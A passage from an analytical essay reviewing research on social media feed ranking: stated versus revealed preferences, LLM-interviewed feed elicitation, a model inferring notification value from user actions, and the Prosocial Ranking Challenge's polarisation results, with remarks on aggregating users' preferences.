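Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked users which feed matched the chosen values, not which one they preferred, so a user could recognise their feed and still find it dull. They also report that the order of posts in the value-based feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06, where 0 means no relationship), so the two orders agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts. They take this as a sign that X's ranking ignores the values users want to see, but a random shuffle would also have a correlation of about zero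 with X's order, so the figure doesn't show which order serves people better.

### Helping people say what they want

Sliders limit users to a fixed list, whereas the written instructions that Threads and Facebook now accept let them ask for anything. But people often leave out things that matter to them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asked for sports scores and news and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. In an interview, the same person named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

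The interviewer was a language model. Its questions covered what the feed was for, then which topics belonged in it, then which qualities made a post good or bad, and it offered examples along the way. It turned the answers into a detailed description, which a language model then used to filter and rank a collection of 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds.

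All 400 participants first described a feed in their own words. Half then had the interview, while the other half wrote a second description with instructions to consider the same kinds of question. Everyone then compared the feeds from their first and second attempts without being told which was which.

| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
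| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written, with guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%. In the feeds from their first descriptions, they liked 50% and disliked 28%. Guidance without an interview made no significant difference, so the benefit didn't come just from a second try.

Nearly three in ten still preferred the feed from their first description. Some found the interview feed repetitive. Others had asked for so many things that few posts met all their requests, and the system filled the feed with posts that missed their main request. A *Star Wars* fan, for example, got fewer *Star Wars* posts after the interview.

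People who had been interviewed also gave lower ratings to posts chosen using their first descriptions than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made them think harder about what they wanted. If so, it may have changed their preferences as well as uncovering them. The experiment compared two ways of stating a preference, and neither feed used engagement, so it can't show whether either feed would have done better than an ordinary one.

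### What young adults do and say about news

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) measured stated and revealed preferences in the same group of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but didn't engage with reliable sources more often.

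The researchers counted participants as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality kind of post after giving it one coin or none. Someone with no strong views could easily meet this criterion by accident, because spreading ten coins evenly over eight posts leaves most posts with one coin. The time limit may also have encouraged hasty reactions. Because the researchers wanted to interview people about the gap, they excluded the four participants who didn't show one. The final sample of 20 can therefore illustrate how people explain the gap, but not how common it is.

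In the interviews, participants chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a news feed for that person from 15 posts. The feeds favoured trustworthy sources and resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random selections did. They contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, unlike the timelines in the Twitter audit.

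Part of the reason may be that participants were choosing for somebody else. The researchers used imaginary users so that participants would be less tempted to give answers that made themselves look good. But people may want others to see a balanced selection of news without wanting one themselves. Tournesol's contributors also judge on other people's behalf, so the same may be true of them.

### Are answers more reliable than behaviour?

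A common objection to stated preferences is that people describe an idealised version of themselves, and may ask for science and fact-checking but then ignore both. The Twitter audit offers some evidence that people don't only describe an idealised self. The tweets they asked for contained about as much hostility to the other side as the ones the algorithm chose, and someone trying to look admirable would probably have asked for less. A preference can also be sincere even if the person often fails to act on it, like the user in the two-selves model who stays longer than they want to.

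Survey answers are also scarce, since each user in the audit judged only about twenty tweets, whereas a platform can record every click. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already train models to predict survey answers, and that using those predictions in ranking can make people more likely to come back. But engagement still dominates ranking, partly because platforms have much more engagement data to learn from.

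People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. In the audit, 56% of participants were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a national survey, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33%. A platform can weight the answers to match its users' ages or politics, but people who answer may still differ from others of the same age and party. Behavioural data cover every user, but someone who scrolls for four hours a day produces far more clicks than someone who visits once a week.

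More data doesn't correct a systematic error. If people reply to posts that annoy them, collecting more replies only measures their annoyance more precisely. Having too few answers mostly causes random error, which a platform can reduce by asking more people, whom it can choose at random. This favours using answers to define the platform's objective and behaviour to predict missing answers.

### Using behaviour to predict stated value

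In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) developed a method of this kind and applied it to notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. They treated value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not. The method requires its designers to assume what one action, called the anchor, means. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose tapping "See less often" and assumed that nobody taps it on a notification they value.

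In a simplified version, let r(b) be the share of notifications with some behaviour b, such as a like, that also get a tap. Let q be the share of unvalued notifications that get one. Since valued notifications never get taps, r(b) is q times the chance that a notification with behaviour b is unvalued. Therefore

P(V = 1 given b) = 1 − r(b)/q

The researchers assume that half of all notifications are valued, which makes q twice the overall tap rate. Suppose 1% of all notifications get a tap, so q is 2%. If 0.2% of liked notifications get a tap, the chance that a liked notification is valued is 1 − 0.2/2, or 90%.

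The full method has to be more complicated because people often click to find out what a tweet is about before deciding that they want fewer like it. If 1.4% of clicked notifications get a tap, the formula gives clicks a value of only 30%, as if clicking were a sign of dislike. But if unvalued notifications get a tap 4% of the time after a click, the right calculation is 1 − 1.4/4, or 65%. In the real data, allowing for this link between clicking and tapping raised the estimate for clicks from 32% to 65%.

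| Action | Estimated chance that the user values the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicking on it | 65% |
| Watching its video | 77% |
| Following its link | 84% |
| Replying | 93% |

Unlike a sum with one fixed weight per action, the method can also take into account how actions combine. When users opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the estimate was 91%. When they clicked on the notification inside the app and then stayed a long time, the estimate was only 64%, presumably because they had been using the app anyway.

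The researchers estimated how clicking affects taps by comparing notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's choices. They call this step a heuristic, and it could easily mislead. For example, if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would click on its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value.

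The estimate for replies also conflicts with Epstein and colleagues' finding. The two studies cover different years, and notifications aren't the same as feeds, but the anchor could also explain some of the difference. If people reply to an annoying post instead of tapping "See less often", the method counts their replies as evidence that they valued it. Using likes as the anchor would cause other errors, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

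Milli, Belli and Hardt therefore recommend checking such a measure against surveys, interviews and the effects of using it. They reported none of these checks, and tested only whether the estimates for different actions looked reasonable. A direct survey question would be a better target than a tap, because people can answer yes as well as no.

### Feeds ranked for social goals

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested whether different rankings could reduce hostility between American political parties. It didn't try to give people what they said they wanted. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five ranking algorithms, and used a browser extension to change what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. It ran for six months, a period that included the 2024 presidential election.

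- Two of the algorithms moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage.
- Another replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth, called Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
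- The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

Across all five algorithms, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth. Only the algorithm that added news and the one that moved down insults and outrage had significant effects individually. The data can't show that these two were better than the other three.

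The effects on engagement were small and mixed. Participants spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the decline was largest with added news and challenges to stereotypes. Viewing time alone would suggest that the changes to X were an improvement for users, but the survey answers don't support that conclusion.

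*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, suggests that users' experience may have suffered because the team had no chance to refine the algorithms with them, or because news about the other side is unpleasant. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects on polarisation if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension didn't work on phones and people who post had no reason to change what they wrote. Some of the team are now building recommenders that Bluesky users will be able to try.

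A small reduction in hostility might justify a slightly less pleasant feed. But that is a judgement about what is good for society, and it doesn't follow from combining users' preferences about their own feeds.

### One user at a time

The experiments with stated preferences mostly avoid the problem of combining different people's preferences. In the Twitter audit, each user's answers determined only that user's timeline, and the interviews and sliders worked the same way. In the three-video example, this would mean showing A to the 51 users and B to the 49. Borda, Copeland and a maximal lottery all give the same result when there is only one voter, so these experiments test the choice of proxy much more than the choice of aggregation rule.

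The notification model combines people by learning one meaning for each pattern of behaviour from everybody's data, without comparing different ways of combining them. Like X's common weights, it therefore treats every user's replies alike. A platform that predicted survey answers from behaviour would have the same problem with any users it couldn't tell apart.

Diverse Approval comes closest to an explicit rule for combining groups. Suppose two parties are of equal size, and 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans would value one post, while 50% of each party would value another. The average is 50% for both posts, but a rule that requires approval from both parties favours the second. Like Tournesol's 20th percentile, this rule gives a minority some power to lower a post's ranking. But in the experiment, a language model predicted what each party would approve of, and nobody compared the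 rule with a plain average of the same predictions.

A direct test would start by asking a representative group of users about the same set of posts. In the audit, each person judged tweets from their own timeline, so most tweets would have had too few judges. Researchers could then combine the same answers in several ways, such as a Borda count, an average and a low percentile, and randomly assign other users to the resulting feeds. After a few months, they could ask those users how satisfied they were and report the results for minorities separately, since a feed could do well on average but serve them badly.
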